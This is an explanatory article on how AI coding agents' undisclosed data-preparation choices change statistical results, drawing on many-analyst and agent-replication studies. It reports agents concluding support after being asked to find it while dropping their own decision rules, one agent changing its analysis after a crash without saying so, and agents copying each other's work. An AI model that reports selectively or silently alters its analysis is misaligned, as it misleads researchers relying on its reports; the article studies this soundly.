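# Hidden analysis choices in data preparation by autonomous AI agents

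## How choices made while preparing data change a result

An analysis agent is an AI system that writes and runs code on a dataset and reports a conclusion with little or no human direction. Most pair a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with a computer on which the model can open files and run commands. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are common examples. A user supplies data and a question, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduced employment, and receives a written answer with numerical results. To prepare the data, the agent chooses which records to keep, deals with extreme and missing values, and builds the variables for the final statistical model. Competent people make these choices differently, and the differences can overturn a conclusion. An agent makes them in minutes, and its report often mentions only some of them.

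Social scientists have begun to hand this work to coding agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. While 81% had tried generative AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists, but 6% or less in public health, communication and education. The sample is not representative, and it probably leans toward people who were already curious about AI, because respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to a paid Claude account. But the survey may understate current use, since it counted only command-line tools and its figures are nine months old. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate by the investor Menlo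 Ventures that annualised spending on AI coding applications rose from about $4.4 billion in 2025 to $34 billion by September 2026. Much of that money pays for ordinary software work, but the increase suggests that 20% is low for today.

### From a data file to a reported number

In a typical job described by Gunsilius and colleagues, a researcher puts the data files in a folder, starts the agent and states the question. The instructions may name an exact research design or amount to "find me something interesting". The agent opens the files, looks at the columns and reads whatever documentation it finds. It then writes a script to clean the data, fits a preliminary model, looks at the output, revises the script and eventually settles on an estimate to report.

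Suppose an agent is analyzing whether a training course raised people's wages, using a file with one row per person. The agent will face several forks, which are points where two or more options are defensible. It must decide whether to include part-time workers. Leaving them out is a sample restriction, a rule about which records enter the analysis. If one person reports an hourly wage three times anyone else's, the agent must keep, remove or alter that value, which is called outlier handling. The agent must also decide whether "wage" means base pay or pay with bonuses, and whether to measure it before or after tax. Turning the raw columns into one measure is called variable construction.

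A specification is one complete set of options, from raw data to estimate. An agent carries out a specification search when it compares the results of different specifications before choosing one. For example, it might fit the wage model with and without an adjustment for age, look at both results and then pick one. This is a specification search even if either model would have been fine alone.

The number of specifications multiplies with each choice. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to this kind of analysis, gives an example with three ways to measure a variable, two ways to process the data, three models and two estimation methods, which make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible results from one dataset and one question. Some combinations may fail even though each part is sound. For instance, an aggressive rule for removing outliers may leave too few records for a complex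 model.

An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, including the population it concerns. "The effect of a course on hourly pay among everyone who enrolled" and "the effect among full-time workers" are different estimands, so their values could differ even if both were estimated perfectly. Gunsilius and colleagues make the same point with the minimum wage, noting that an agent that looks at teenagers tests a different hypothesis from one that looks at adults.

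The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the true effect is zero and the model's other assumptions hold. By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A valid test with that threshold gives a false positive in at most 5% of datasets where the true effect is zero. This limit assumes that the analyst chose the test before seeing the data.

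### A worked example with one extreme wage

Six people took the course and six did not. Their hourly wages afterwards, in dollars, were:

- treated: 13, 15, 16, 17, 19, 45
- control: 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15

Welch's t-test compares the means of two groups without assuming that the groups are equally spread out. It divides the difference in means by its standard error, √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s² is the variance of a group and n its size. The result, t, is converted to a p-value using the degrees of freedom, an adjustment for how little data there is. The control group has a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 3.5 throughout, and the other figures depend on how the 45 is handled.

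| Rule for the 45 | Treated mean | Difference | Standard error | t | Degrees of freedom | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 20.8 | 8.3 | 4.96 | 1.68 | 5.2 | 0.15 |
| Drop it | 16.0 | 3.5 | 1.26 | 2.78 | 7.9 | 0.02 |
| Replace it with 19 | 16.5 | 4.0 | 1.22 | 3.27 | 9.5 | 0.01 |

Keeping the 45 more than doubles the apparent benefit of the course, giving the largest difference but also the weakest evidence. It raises the variance of the treated group from 5 to 144, so the noise grows faster than the difference.

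Each rule can be defended. An analyst could keep the 45 because it may be a real wage, and finding someone a very good job is what a course should do. Dropping it is also defensible, since it may be a typing error or belong to someone with an earlier qualification, and one person in six should not decide the answer. Replacing it with the next highest value, known as winsorising, keeps the person in the data as a top earner but limits their effect on the mean. The rules also change the estimand. Dropping the 45 means the comparison no longer covers very high earners, while replacing it limits the comparison to wages under a ceiling.

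Published studies do not agree on which reaction times count as too slow. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, reviewed roughly 30 psychology articles and found that "too slow" could mean the slowest 2.5% or 10% of responses, anything slower than 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 2,000, 3,000 or 5,000 milliseconds, or various distances from the mean. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so an analyst can justify any of them.

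A reader of the final report sees one row of the table, which might be written as "Participants earned $3.50 an hour more than the comparison group (p = 0.02)." If the code dropped the 45 and the text does not mention it, that is a silent decision, a choice made in the code but not stated in the report. Even a report that mentions the exclusion usually leaves out the 0.15.

### Undisclosed flexibility and repeated tests

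The freedom to choose among such options, especially after seeing the data, is called researcher degrees of freedom. Simmons and colleagues measured how it affects the nominal 5% false-positive rate.

If there is no effect, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, and ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tests on the same data are rarely independent, however. Two ways of cleaning one wage variable produce similar numbers and tend to give false positives together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. If all ten tests were identical, that chance would be 5%.

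Because real choices overlap, Simmons and colleagues simulated them. They generated 15,000 samples with no true effect and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant. A researcher who could test two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5, and their average had a false-positive rate of 9.5%, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. The rate was 7.7% with the option to add ten observations per group if the first test was not significant, 11.7% with flexible use of gender as a control variable, and 12.6% with the option to drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four options, it was 61%. The simulation did not include the option to exclude participants, so the data preparation choices in the wage example would raise the rate further.

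They also showed the effect with real participants. University students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. In the reported analysis, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). The song could not have caused this difference, yet every number in the short write-up was true. The write-up left out a third song, a long list of other questions, and that the researchers had checked the results after every ten or so participants. It also presented only the analysis that adjusted for the age of each student's father, although p was 0.33 without that adjustment.

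They proposed disclosure as a remedy, including that researchers who remove observations should also report the result with those observations included. In the wage example, readers would see both 0.15 and 0.02 and could judge for themselves.

### Why a single test can be enough

It is tempting to conclude that the trouble lies in running many tests, and that an analyst who runs only one is safe. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed that this is wrong. They distinguish four procedures:

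1. The analyst runs the only test available.
2. The analyst could have run several tests but fixed one in advance.
3. The analyst runs one test on the data, but would have run a different one had the data looked different.
4. The analyst runs many tests and reports the best.

Most researchers, when challenged, reply that they did not run many tests and report the best result. Gelman and Loken argue that this reply misses the point, because researchers usually run a single test but would have chosen a different one if the data had been different, and that is enough to invalidate the p-value.

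For example, suppose the training course has no effect on men or women. An analyst looks at the averages, sees a more striking gap among women, and tests only women, but would have tested only men if their gap had been more striking. The analyst runs only one test, but if they always pick the sex with the larger gap relative to its noise, that test will be significant whenever either of the two possible tests would have been. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the analyst had run both tests and reported the more significant one.

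The analysts described here have not cheated, and Gelman and Loken regret that words like "fishing" and "p-hacking" suggest otherwise. Refining a hypothesis in light of the data can be good science. But they argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has to accept questions about analyses that were never run, because a p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, and so on what the analyst would have done with those data. They add that the problem is worst when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy.

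In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman wrote that he saw little difference between choices in processing and choices in analysis, because both create forking paths. An agent normally looks at the data before it chooses a specification, so knowing that it ran only one model is weak reassurance.

### Human teams on the same data

The arguments so far show that results could vary. Many-analyst studies measure how much results actually vary when independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data.

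*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means doubled odds of a red card for players with dark skin. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 combinations of control variables. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and the quality ratings they gave one another did not readily explain the spread in results. The organisers had already assembled the dataset and had the players' skin tone rated from photographs, so the teams had fewer preparation choices than someone starting from raw records.

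Two larger projects followed. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams examine whether immigration reduces public support for welfare policies. Short and colleagues count it, along with the referee study, among the projects in which teams analyzed the same data differently and got different results. Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 teams in finance the same trading records and a set of hypotheses about market quality, meaning how well a market works for those who trade in it. The term nonstandard error comes from that project and refers to the spread of estimates across analysts who use the same data. The ordinary standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from having a sample, so it does not reflect disagreement among analysts. Researchers have since given AI agents versions of all three exercises and found that the agents also disagree.

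*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) used a stratified random sample of 100 published studies, which answers the objection that organisers pick contentious questions and messy data. At least five analysts reexamined one claim from each study, for 504 reanalyses in all. Only 34% of the new effect sizes fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Conclusions were more consistent, as 74% of reanalyses agreed with the original, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Experiments were more robust than observational studies. Studies with large samples were not visibly more robust, so collecting more data may not solve the problem.

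These figures may well make the literature look more reliable than it is. The team excluded studies whose published results it could not reproduce, and the analysts had the original papers, which could have drawn their choices toward the original ones. Some analysts may have wanted to find something different, which would have the opposite effect.

### Running the alternatives

Recruiting dozens of teams is slow, but a single analyst can list the defensible options for each choice and run the analysis on every combination. Steegen et al. (2016) named this method multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They argue that the same raw data can yield several datasets, depending on how researchers process the data, and that any arbitrariness in the processing carries over into the result.

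Steegen et al. demonstrated this with a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects religiosity differently in single women and in women in relationships (p = 0.012 in the first sample). They found five choices in preparing the data, including which cycle days count as fertile and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles. Where possible, they took the options from other papers by Durante and collaborators, so that the original researchers would have little reason to call them unreasonable. For the first sample, this gave 180 combinations, of which 60 were internally inconsistent. Only seven of the remaining 120 produced a significant result.

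The second sample was less one-sided, with 88 of 210 specifications significant for religiosity. The method also helps identify which choice mattered. One answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. For social political attitudes, counting these women as single nearly always produced a significant effect, while counting them as being in relationships never did. A clearer question would have removed the need for this choice. Preregistration would only have selected one of the 210 specifications in advance.

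*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a plot, also called a specification curve, that shows the estimates from many specifications in order of size. Marks below each estimate show which options produced it, so a reader can see whether, for example, all the high estimates share one rule for outliers. The paper applied this method to a much-debated claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications with five forks, the estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 (about 2%) were statistically significant.

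Counting significant results is not a proper test, because all the specifications use the same data. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between name and deaths, and rerun all 1,728 specifications. They repeat this many times to see what the whole curve looks like when there is no effect, then compare the real curve with those results.

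Both methods depend on someone's list of reasonable options, and critics dispute how much the spread of results means when that list is poor. Steegen et al. concede that the exercise is subjective, but they consider reporting a single unexplained specification far more misleading.

### Forks, errors and selective reporting

Some differences between two analyses are errors rather than forks. Short and colleagues consider a specification defensible if it could survive peer review as the only one applied to the question. An error fails that test, as when a survey records missing wages as −99 and the code averages them in as though people earned minus 99 dollars an hour.

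Such errors are easy to miss because the code still runs. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compares agents with ordinary chatbots and finds that agents eliminate almost all failures in which a script crashes or does not return every result, but only about half of those in which it runs and returns a wrong value. Human analysts make such mistakes too. Aczel and colleagues list undiscovered errors among the sources of variation between analysts, so the spread of results in a many-analyst study can reflect mistakes as well as defensible disagreement.

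Selective reporting means reporting a result because of what it shows and leaving out the alternatives that were tried. This is a fault even if every specification is sound, because the reported one was chosen for its result.

The line of code that drops the 45 from the wage data could be one option at a fork, an error or selective reporting. It is one option at a fork if the analyst had decided beforehand to exclude wages above 40. It is an error if the analyst dropped the value as a typing mistake but a payslip in the files confirms that the wage was 45. It is selective reporting if the analyst first computed 0.15, then 0.02, and did not report the 0.15. The published sentence would be identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, a reader needs the original records, the code and some evidence of what the analyst had already seen when making the choice.

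## Sample rules that the documentation leaves out

Published papers also omit choices about data preparation, and anyone who repeats the analysis has to guess them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested how agents fill such gaps. They had Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) try to reproduce a 2014 paper by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which found no general effect of immigration on public support for social policy. The immigration project with 73 human teams started from the same paper.

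Brady and Finnigan used the 1996 and 2006 waves of the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which asks the same questions in many countries. Respondents said whether the government should be responsible for jobs, health care, housing, old-age support, unemployment support and reducing income differences. Brady and Finnigan modeled how these answers related to immigration in each country and reported 72 country-level coefficients.

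Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent ten times in each of five conditions. The conditions ranged from giving the agent the data and the research question to giving it Brady and Finnigan's whole paper, their code and web access. Without the code, the agent had to make four choices that Brady and Finnigan had not described in the paper or its supplement.

### Four undocumented choices

The 1996 file records household income as a number and uses 999,996 for people who gave no answer. Treating this code as an income is the same error as averaging in wages of −99, but with a larger effect. If nine households have an income of 30,000 and a tenth has the code, the average is about 127,000. The error doesn't change the number of respondents, so checking that number won't reveal it. An agent that recognises the code must still choose between dropping the person, which removes people who prefer not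 to state their income, and keeping them with an estimated income.

The models also adjusted for self-employment, so the agent has to decide how to code students, retired people and others outside the labour force. They drop out if the agent treats a blank answer as missing and the model uses only complete records, but they stay if the agent codes them as not self-employed. Dropping them tilts the sample toward people in work, which matters in a study of support for pensions and unemployment benefits. It also changes the estimand from the effect of immigration on the attitudes of all adults to something closer to its effect on the attitudes of the workforce.

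The 1996 file has seven education categories and the 2006 file has six. The paper used three: less than secondary, secondary, and university or above. Someone who started university but didn't finish could reasonably go into the second or the third. This choice mostly moves people between groups, and removes them from the sample only if the agent leaves one of the original codes without a category. If the agent draws the line in a different place for each wave, some of the apparent change in education between 1996 and 2006 comes from the coding.

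The fourth choice was the omitted country, the only one without its own yes-or-no variable in the models. It serves as the baseline for the others. Alizadeh and colleagues list this among the choices that construct the sample, but the baseline country's respondents remain in the data. Using France as the baseline instead of Sweden changes the coefficients on the country variables but not the immigration coefficient. The sample would change only if an agent misread "omitted" and deleted that country's respondents.

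Across runs, the different readings changed the number of respondents for each outcome by up to about 1,000. For comparison, the data archive GESIS lists 1996 samples of 2,151 people in Australia, 1,312 in France and 1,182 in Canada. The difference between two runs could therefore be about as large as one of the smaller national samples, although the people affected may be spread over many countries. Alizadeh and colleagues do not break the figure down by choice, so it is unclear which choice mattered most.

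The agents also had more help than someone working from the paper alone. Their instructions named the relevant survey columns and the three education categories, explained the codes for labour-market status, and aligned the country codes of the two waves. An agent without this help would have had to make more choices, and its samples might have varied more.

### What the authors' code settled

Brady and Finnigan archived their script for the statistics program Stata, and the script resolves all four choices. Agents that had it reproduced the published coefficients exactly. The one remaining mismatch was a misprint in the original, which gives a coefficient two significance stars instead of one.

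Without the script, the agents almost never reproduced a coefficient exactly, except when Codex had the published results. Alizadeh and colleagues counted a coefficient as exact if the odds ratio, the z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the significance marker all matched. With the methods text alone, the average was below 1% for Claude Code and 1.1% for Codex. Adding the published results raised Codex to 39.4%, but Claude Code stayed below 1%. The agents did much better on a looser test that required only the right sign and significance. With the least information, Claude Code passed for 68.6% of coefficients and Codex for 77.8%. With the model specification, these rates rose to 92.5% and 97.8%. The gaps in the documentation therefore made the exact numbers hard to recover but affected the conclusions much less.

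Sample rules do not explain every mismatch. Some runs probably used Python routines whose results differ from Stata's in the third decimal place. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the documentation for most of the persistent errors, but they base this on the cells they inspected. They also report ten runs per condition in the methods but describe five Codex runs in one of the results.

Human teams have the same difficulty. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, had 85 teams reproduce the immigration paper, randomly giving some teams the code and others only a description of the methods and results. Teams with the code matched 76.9% of results to the second decimal place, compared with 48.1% for teams without it. They matched sign and significance for 95.7% of results, compared with 89.3%. The two studies score reproduction differently, so their percentages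 can't be used to compare agents with people. But in both, the code helped much more with exact numbers than with conclusions.

The problem extends beyond this one paper. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 social science papers that human checkers had already reproduced. The three best agents matched the sign of 85–91% of coefficients. Kohler and colleagues traced the errors mostly to methods that the papers had not fully specified, and less often to the agents, though this split is approximate because a language model did the tracing. When agents also have the original code, their task is largely to run it, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found them close to reliable on 221 such tasks from 54 papers.

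An archived script shows what the authors did, but not whether they were right. If the script codes retired people as not self-employed, for example, another analyst could still defend leaving them out of the sample. An agent that copies the script will reproduce this choice exactly, along with any mistakes in the script.

### Agents and human teams designing their own tests

Alizadeh and colleagues also let the agents design their own tests of the immigration hypothesis. Each agent completed 20 runs with survey waves from 1985 to 2016. In each run it wrote a plan, carried out the analysis and chose a verdict of support, lack of support, or not testable. The comparison group was a random sample of 20 of the 73 human teams.

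Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. In every group, most estimates had a 95% confidence interval that included zero. For jobs, unemployment support and income differences, neither agent's estimates were distinguishable from the human ones. Both agents' estimates differed from the human ones on a scale that combined several outcomes, perhaps because the agents built the scale more uniformly. Claude Code's estimates also differed on housing and health care, and Codex's on old-age support.

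More estimates did not mean a wider choice of samples. Half of the Claude Code runs used the 13 countries from the original paper in at least one model, compared with 30% of Codex runs and 25% of human teams. Only 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of human teams. An agent can therefore report 50 specifications and still barely vary a contested decision about the sample.

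Alizadeh and colleagues found that 15 recorded choices, such as the outcome and the set of countries, explained 22% of the variation between estimates within a run for Codex and about 1% for Claude Code. They suggest that much of the rest for Claude Code comes from random seeds, details of data preparation and the way the agent wrote its code, but they did not measure these directly. They identified the recorded choices with an automated text search, which may have missed some. Still, judging by the 1% figure, a checklist of the usual choices could miss most of what changes an agent's estimates.

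### Asking the agents to look for support

The agents repeated the task under two other sets of instructions. One included a persona, a short text that gives an agent a belief or an attitude toward the hypothesis, in this case the belief that immigration reduces support for social policy. The average estimate barely changed for either agent. The number of runs in which the agent judged the hypothesis supported rose from two to five of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance. A modest effect is still possible, but detecting one would take a much larger experiment.

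In the other set, the agents were asked to look for results that favoured the hypothesis. Again the estimates changed little. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the number of Claude Code runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported rose from two in 20 to 18, while the number for Codex rose from three to five.

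An agent can run 50 models and base its conclusion on the favourable ones without changing the other estimates. This is selective reporting, in this case done on request. A specification curve of all 50 estimates would look normal, and only someone who compared it with the written conclusion would notice the problem.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance which results will count as support, for instance that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. Eleven of Claude Code's plans had such a rule under ordinary instructions, and eight did when the agent was looking for support. Missing rules can explain only part of the change. When the agent was looking for support, 12 plans had no rule and 18 runs found support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule found support.

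The written conclusions changed more than the plans. Claude Code quoted a rule from the plan in ten of its 20 conclusions under ordinary instructions, but in only two when it was looking for support. In one run, the agent decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 effects pointing in the expected direction counted as support. A rule in the plan offers little protection unless someone checks that the agent applied it in the conclusion.

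The experiment covers one question and two agents, and only one agent changed its verdicts much. The instructions also told the agents that the original study had found no general effect, which may have made a verdict of support less likely in the ordinary runs. Nobody asked the human teams to look for support, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have responded the same way.

### When a filter is a mistake

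The agents in the immigration study had to guess because the information was missing, which is easier to defend than guessing when the answer is in the files. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave agents the data, analysis code and paper for each of eight studies of brain activity in mice. The agents had to convert each dataset to a common format and use it to train a decoder, a model that predicts an animal's behaviour or task conditions from its neural activity. To do this, they had to decide which neurons, recording sessions and trials (single repetitions of a task) to keep.

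Claude Code, with Opus 4.6, and Codex, with GPT-5.4, each processed every dataset three times, for 48 runs in all. In early tests, Zhang and Branson had seen agents guess what a field meant from its name and skip basic checks, so they instructed the agents to compare the data, code and text before writing the conversion script, for example by checking the number of trials against the paper.

Two human evaluators then rated 1,236 decisions against solutions the researchers had written by hand. They could rate a decision as incorrect, concerning, acceptable, matching the reference or better than the reference. This scale allows for forks, because an agent could depart from the reference and still receive a good rating. For one dataset, every Codex run measured an input in seconds, while the reference used minutes. The instructions had not specified a unit, and the difference did not affect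 the decoder.

Zhang and Branson sorted the poor decisions by type. Filtering errors were inconsistent or unjustified rules for excluding neurons, trials or sessions, including rules with the wrong threshold. Unchecked assumptions were false beliefs about what the data contained that the agent did not test against the raw data, the documentation or the code. One example is applying a common convention to a dataset that does not follow it. Reading 999,996 as an income would be another. Assumptions that came from a confusing variable name had a separate category. The remaining categories covered time resolution, complex processing steps and miscellaneous mistakes.

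Even with a reference solution, the two expert evaluators did not always agree on what counted as a mistake. They gave the same broad verdict on 90% of decisions, mainly because most decisions were fine. Of the 218 decisions that at least one evaluator rated as incorrect or concerning, only 95 were rated that way by both. The boundary between a poor choice and an unusual one is therefore uncertain, and any error rate depends partly on who did the rating.

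Checking the results alone would not have settled these cases. Only 11 of the 48 runs matched the reference on every measured property of the final dataset and decoder. This comparison counts harmless differences as failures and also misses real errors. One Claude Code run grouped the recordings into such long time intervals that it lost much of the detail in the neural activity, yet its decoder performed better than the reference.

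Most errors appeared as variation between repeated runs. For more than 20% of subtasks, the ratings of an agent's three runs differed by at least one grade. For about 5%, they differed by three grades, the difference between a match and an incorrect decision. In one dataset, two Codex runs kept all 44 recording sessions and the third kept 12. A user who ran the agent only once might have received the third version, with working code and no sign that sessions were missing.

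Newer models and better instructions reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The best combination, Opus 5 with revised instructions, averaged 91% on the ratings. That score may be optimistic, because Zhang and Branson revised the instructions after seeing how agents failed on the same datasets. An AI judge, guided by the reference solutions, also produced these later ratings. Without those solutions, AI judges found only 28% to 56% of the mistakes that the first human evaluator identified, so asking another agent to check the filters is a weak safeguard.

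### When every run makes the same choice

Rerunning an agent exposes mistakes it makes only some of the time, but not a rule it applies every time. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found such a rule in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. They used a public dataset of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for macular degeneration, which damages central vision. The original researchers had published their code, which provided reference results.

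Wu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three products: Chat, which is conversational; Code, which writes and runs programs; and Cowork, which works most independently. Each product ran three tasks three times each, for 27 runs in total. In one task, the agent only proposed research questions. In another, it received definitions of the outcomes and had to plan and carry out the analysis. In the third, it received a detailed plan written by the researchers.

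One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The original analysis of this outcome included 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs and one of the three Cowork runs included 5,794. These runs left out 184 eyes because they used a strict inequality, which excludes values exactly on the boundary. In code, the difference can be a single character, such as ">" instead of "≥".

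Wu and colleagues call this an error because it departs from the published analysis. Whether such a rule is wrong depends on what the analyst knew. If a plan calls for patients aged 50 or over, code that keeps only those older than 50 is a mistake. If the plan says "older patients", either rule is defensible, and the report should state which one the analyst used. The agent that wrote its own plan was closer to the second case, since it had the outcome definitions but no explicit boundary for the cohort. The detailed plan stated the boundary, and seven of the eight runs that finished with that plan had the correct 5,978 eyes. The eighth had 5,809, which is harder to defend because the boundary had been given.

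Readers could not tell from the results that eyes were missing. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in all completed runs, whichever cohort they used. Five of the six Chat and Code runs reported that each extra letter of starting vision multiplied the rate of reaching the target by 1.075. Over five letters this is 1.075⁵, or about 1.44, almost the same as the published 1.43. The missing eyes made little difference here, but readers could not have learned that from the results alone. In another dataset, the people on the boundary might differ more from the rest.

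The detailed plan fixed the cohort, but all eight completed runs then made a different error. They included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan said to leave it out and explained why. In four runs the five-letter figure fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, while in the other four it stayed near 1.43, still close to the published figure. The paper is not entirely clear about this error, since a note to its results describes the injection count as a required variable that the agent handled incorrectly. On either account, the agent repeatedly failed to follow the plan.

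In one Chat run, the agent planned to treat starting vision as a continuous number, but its script divided vision into categories and crashed. The agent fixed the problem, reran the analysis and reported the new results without mentioning the change. Fixing a crash is ordinary work, and nothing suggests that the agent chose the new version for its results. But anyone who ran the original script would get a crash instead of the reported numbers.

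This was a small study of one model and one dataset, which the original researchers had already cleaned. When Wu and colleagues asked the model about the published paper without supplying any files, it gave the correct cohort size of 5,978. The agent's analyses nevertheless reported 5,794, so the model's ability to produce the published figure did not lead the agent to correct its own.

Agreement between runs is convincing only if their errors are independent. If each of the six Chat and Code runs had an independent one-in-five chance of using the strict inequality, all six would use it about once in 16,000 attempts, and a unanimous result would be good evidence against a slip. But the runs used the same model and the same instructions, so a tendency in the model could affect all of them. The six matching cohorts therefore show that the agent is consistent, but they provide little evidence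 that the rule is right.

A majority vote has the same weakness. In the Allen Brain Observatory data that Zhang and Branson used, five of the six runs kept about 71% as many neurons as the reference solution and the sixth kept 101%, so the smaller set would have won a vote. Disagreement between runs doesn't prove a mistake either. In the immigration study, the runs differed partly because the paper allowed several readings. To judge the filter in the eye data, someone has to find the 184 eyes on the boundary and decide whether they belong in the study.

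## One market dataset, 150 agents and the choice of measure

Agents can keep the same records and still reach opposite conclusions, because they also have to decide what to measure. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of stock market data and the same six questions. On one question, the agents split into two groups with opposite answers, all statistically significant, solely because they constructed variables differently. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports more results from the same experiment.

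### Six questions about one fund

The data cover SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. They contain every trade and every change in the best available prices from 2015 to 2024, more than 7 billion rows in all. Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents in Claude Code, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on the more expensive Opus 4.6.

The agents had to find out whether market efficiency, the quoted spread, the realized spread, trading volume, volatility and price impact had changed over the decade. The quoted spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The realized spread is the part of that gap kept as gross profit by the trader who posted the price. Price impact is how far trading moves the price. For each question, an agent chose a measure, estimated its average change per year and explained the result in a report.

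The design follows Menkveld and colleagues' finance project with 164 human teams. Each agent worked in a container, a sealed software environment, because agents in trial runs without containers had found and copied one another's work. The agents first worked alone, then revised their reports after written reviews from two AI evaluators, and again after reading the five top-rated reports. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

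The table shows the results of the first stage, in percent per year. The agents had reported in different units, so Gao and Xiao had a separate AI agent read each agent's code and convert the estimates. Any mistakes in that step would look like disagreement between analysts.

| Question | Median estimate | Interquartile range | Fork that explains most | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Signed or absolute values | 0.17 |
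| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Trend in the measure or its logarithm | 0.88 |
| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 0.14 |
| Volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 0.95 |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Trend in the measure or its logarithm | 0.21 |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 0.62 |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it measures the spread of the middle half of the estimates. R² is the share of the variance in the estimates that a fork explains. It is 0 if an agent's choice at the fork does not help predict its estimate, and 1 if the choice predicts the estimate exactly.

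A high R² does not mean the agents disagreed much. For the quoted spread, one fork explains 88% of the variance, but the variance was small, and all 150 agents found a decline. The instructions defined the quoted spread, which left the agents few choices.

### Dollars or shares

The question on volume was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it rose about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 measured it in shares and found that it fell about 4.6% a year. Estimates within each group were close, with interquartile ranges of 0.25 percentage points for dollars and 0.11 for shares.

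Both answers are correct because the two measures are different estimands. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, and SPY's price more than doubled over the decade. If traders exchange 100 shares at $200 in one year and 80 shares at $400 in a later one, share volume falls by 20% while dollar volume rises by 60%, from $20,000 to $32,000. Dollar volume suits a question about flows of money, and share volume suits one about trading activity. Adding "in dollars" to the question would have removed the choice between them.

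Neither the significance tests nor the standard errors revealed the problem. All 150 volume estimates were significant at the 5% level. Across the six questions, the interquartile range of the agents' estimates was between 0.6 and 15 times the median agent's standard error, and for four of the questions it was more than three times as large. Anyone who read a single report and took its standard error as the full uncertainty would usually have been far too confident.

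The agents split similarly over how to measure price impact. The 84 that measured how far the price moved after individual trades found a median fall of 13.0% a year. Another 60 used the Amihud ratio, which divides the size of a price change by the dollar volume traded, and found a median fall of 2.75%. The remaining six used a third measure and found a median rise of 3.0%.

### Signed or absolute values

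Market efficiency is harder to measure, because no single statistic defines it. The instructions described an efficient market as one where prices follow a random walk, meaning that past price changes don't help predict the next one. Of the 150 agents, 87 tested this with autocorrelation, the correlation between one return and the one before it, which is zero for a random walk. The other 63 used a variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter intervals and equals 1 for a random walk.

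The agents that chose autocorrelation then had to decide whether to keep its sign. Those that used absolute values found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a median fall of 0.6%.

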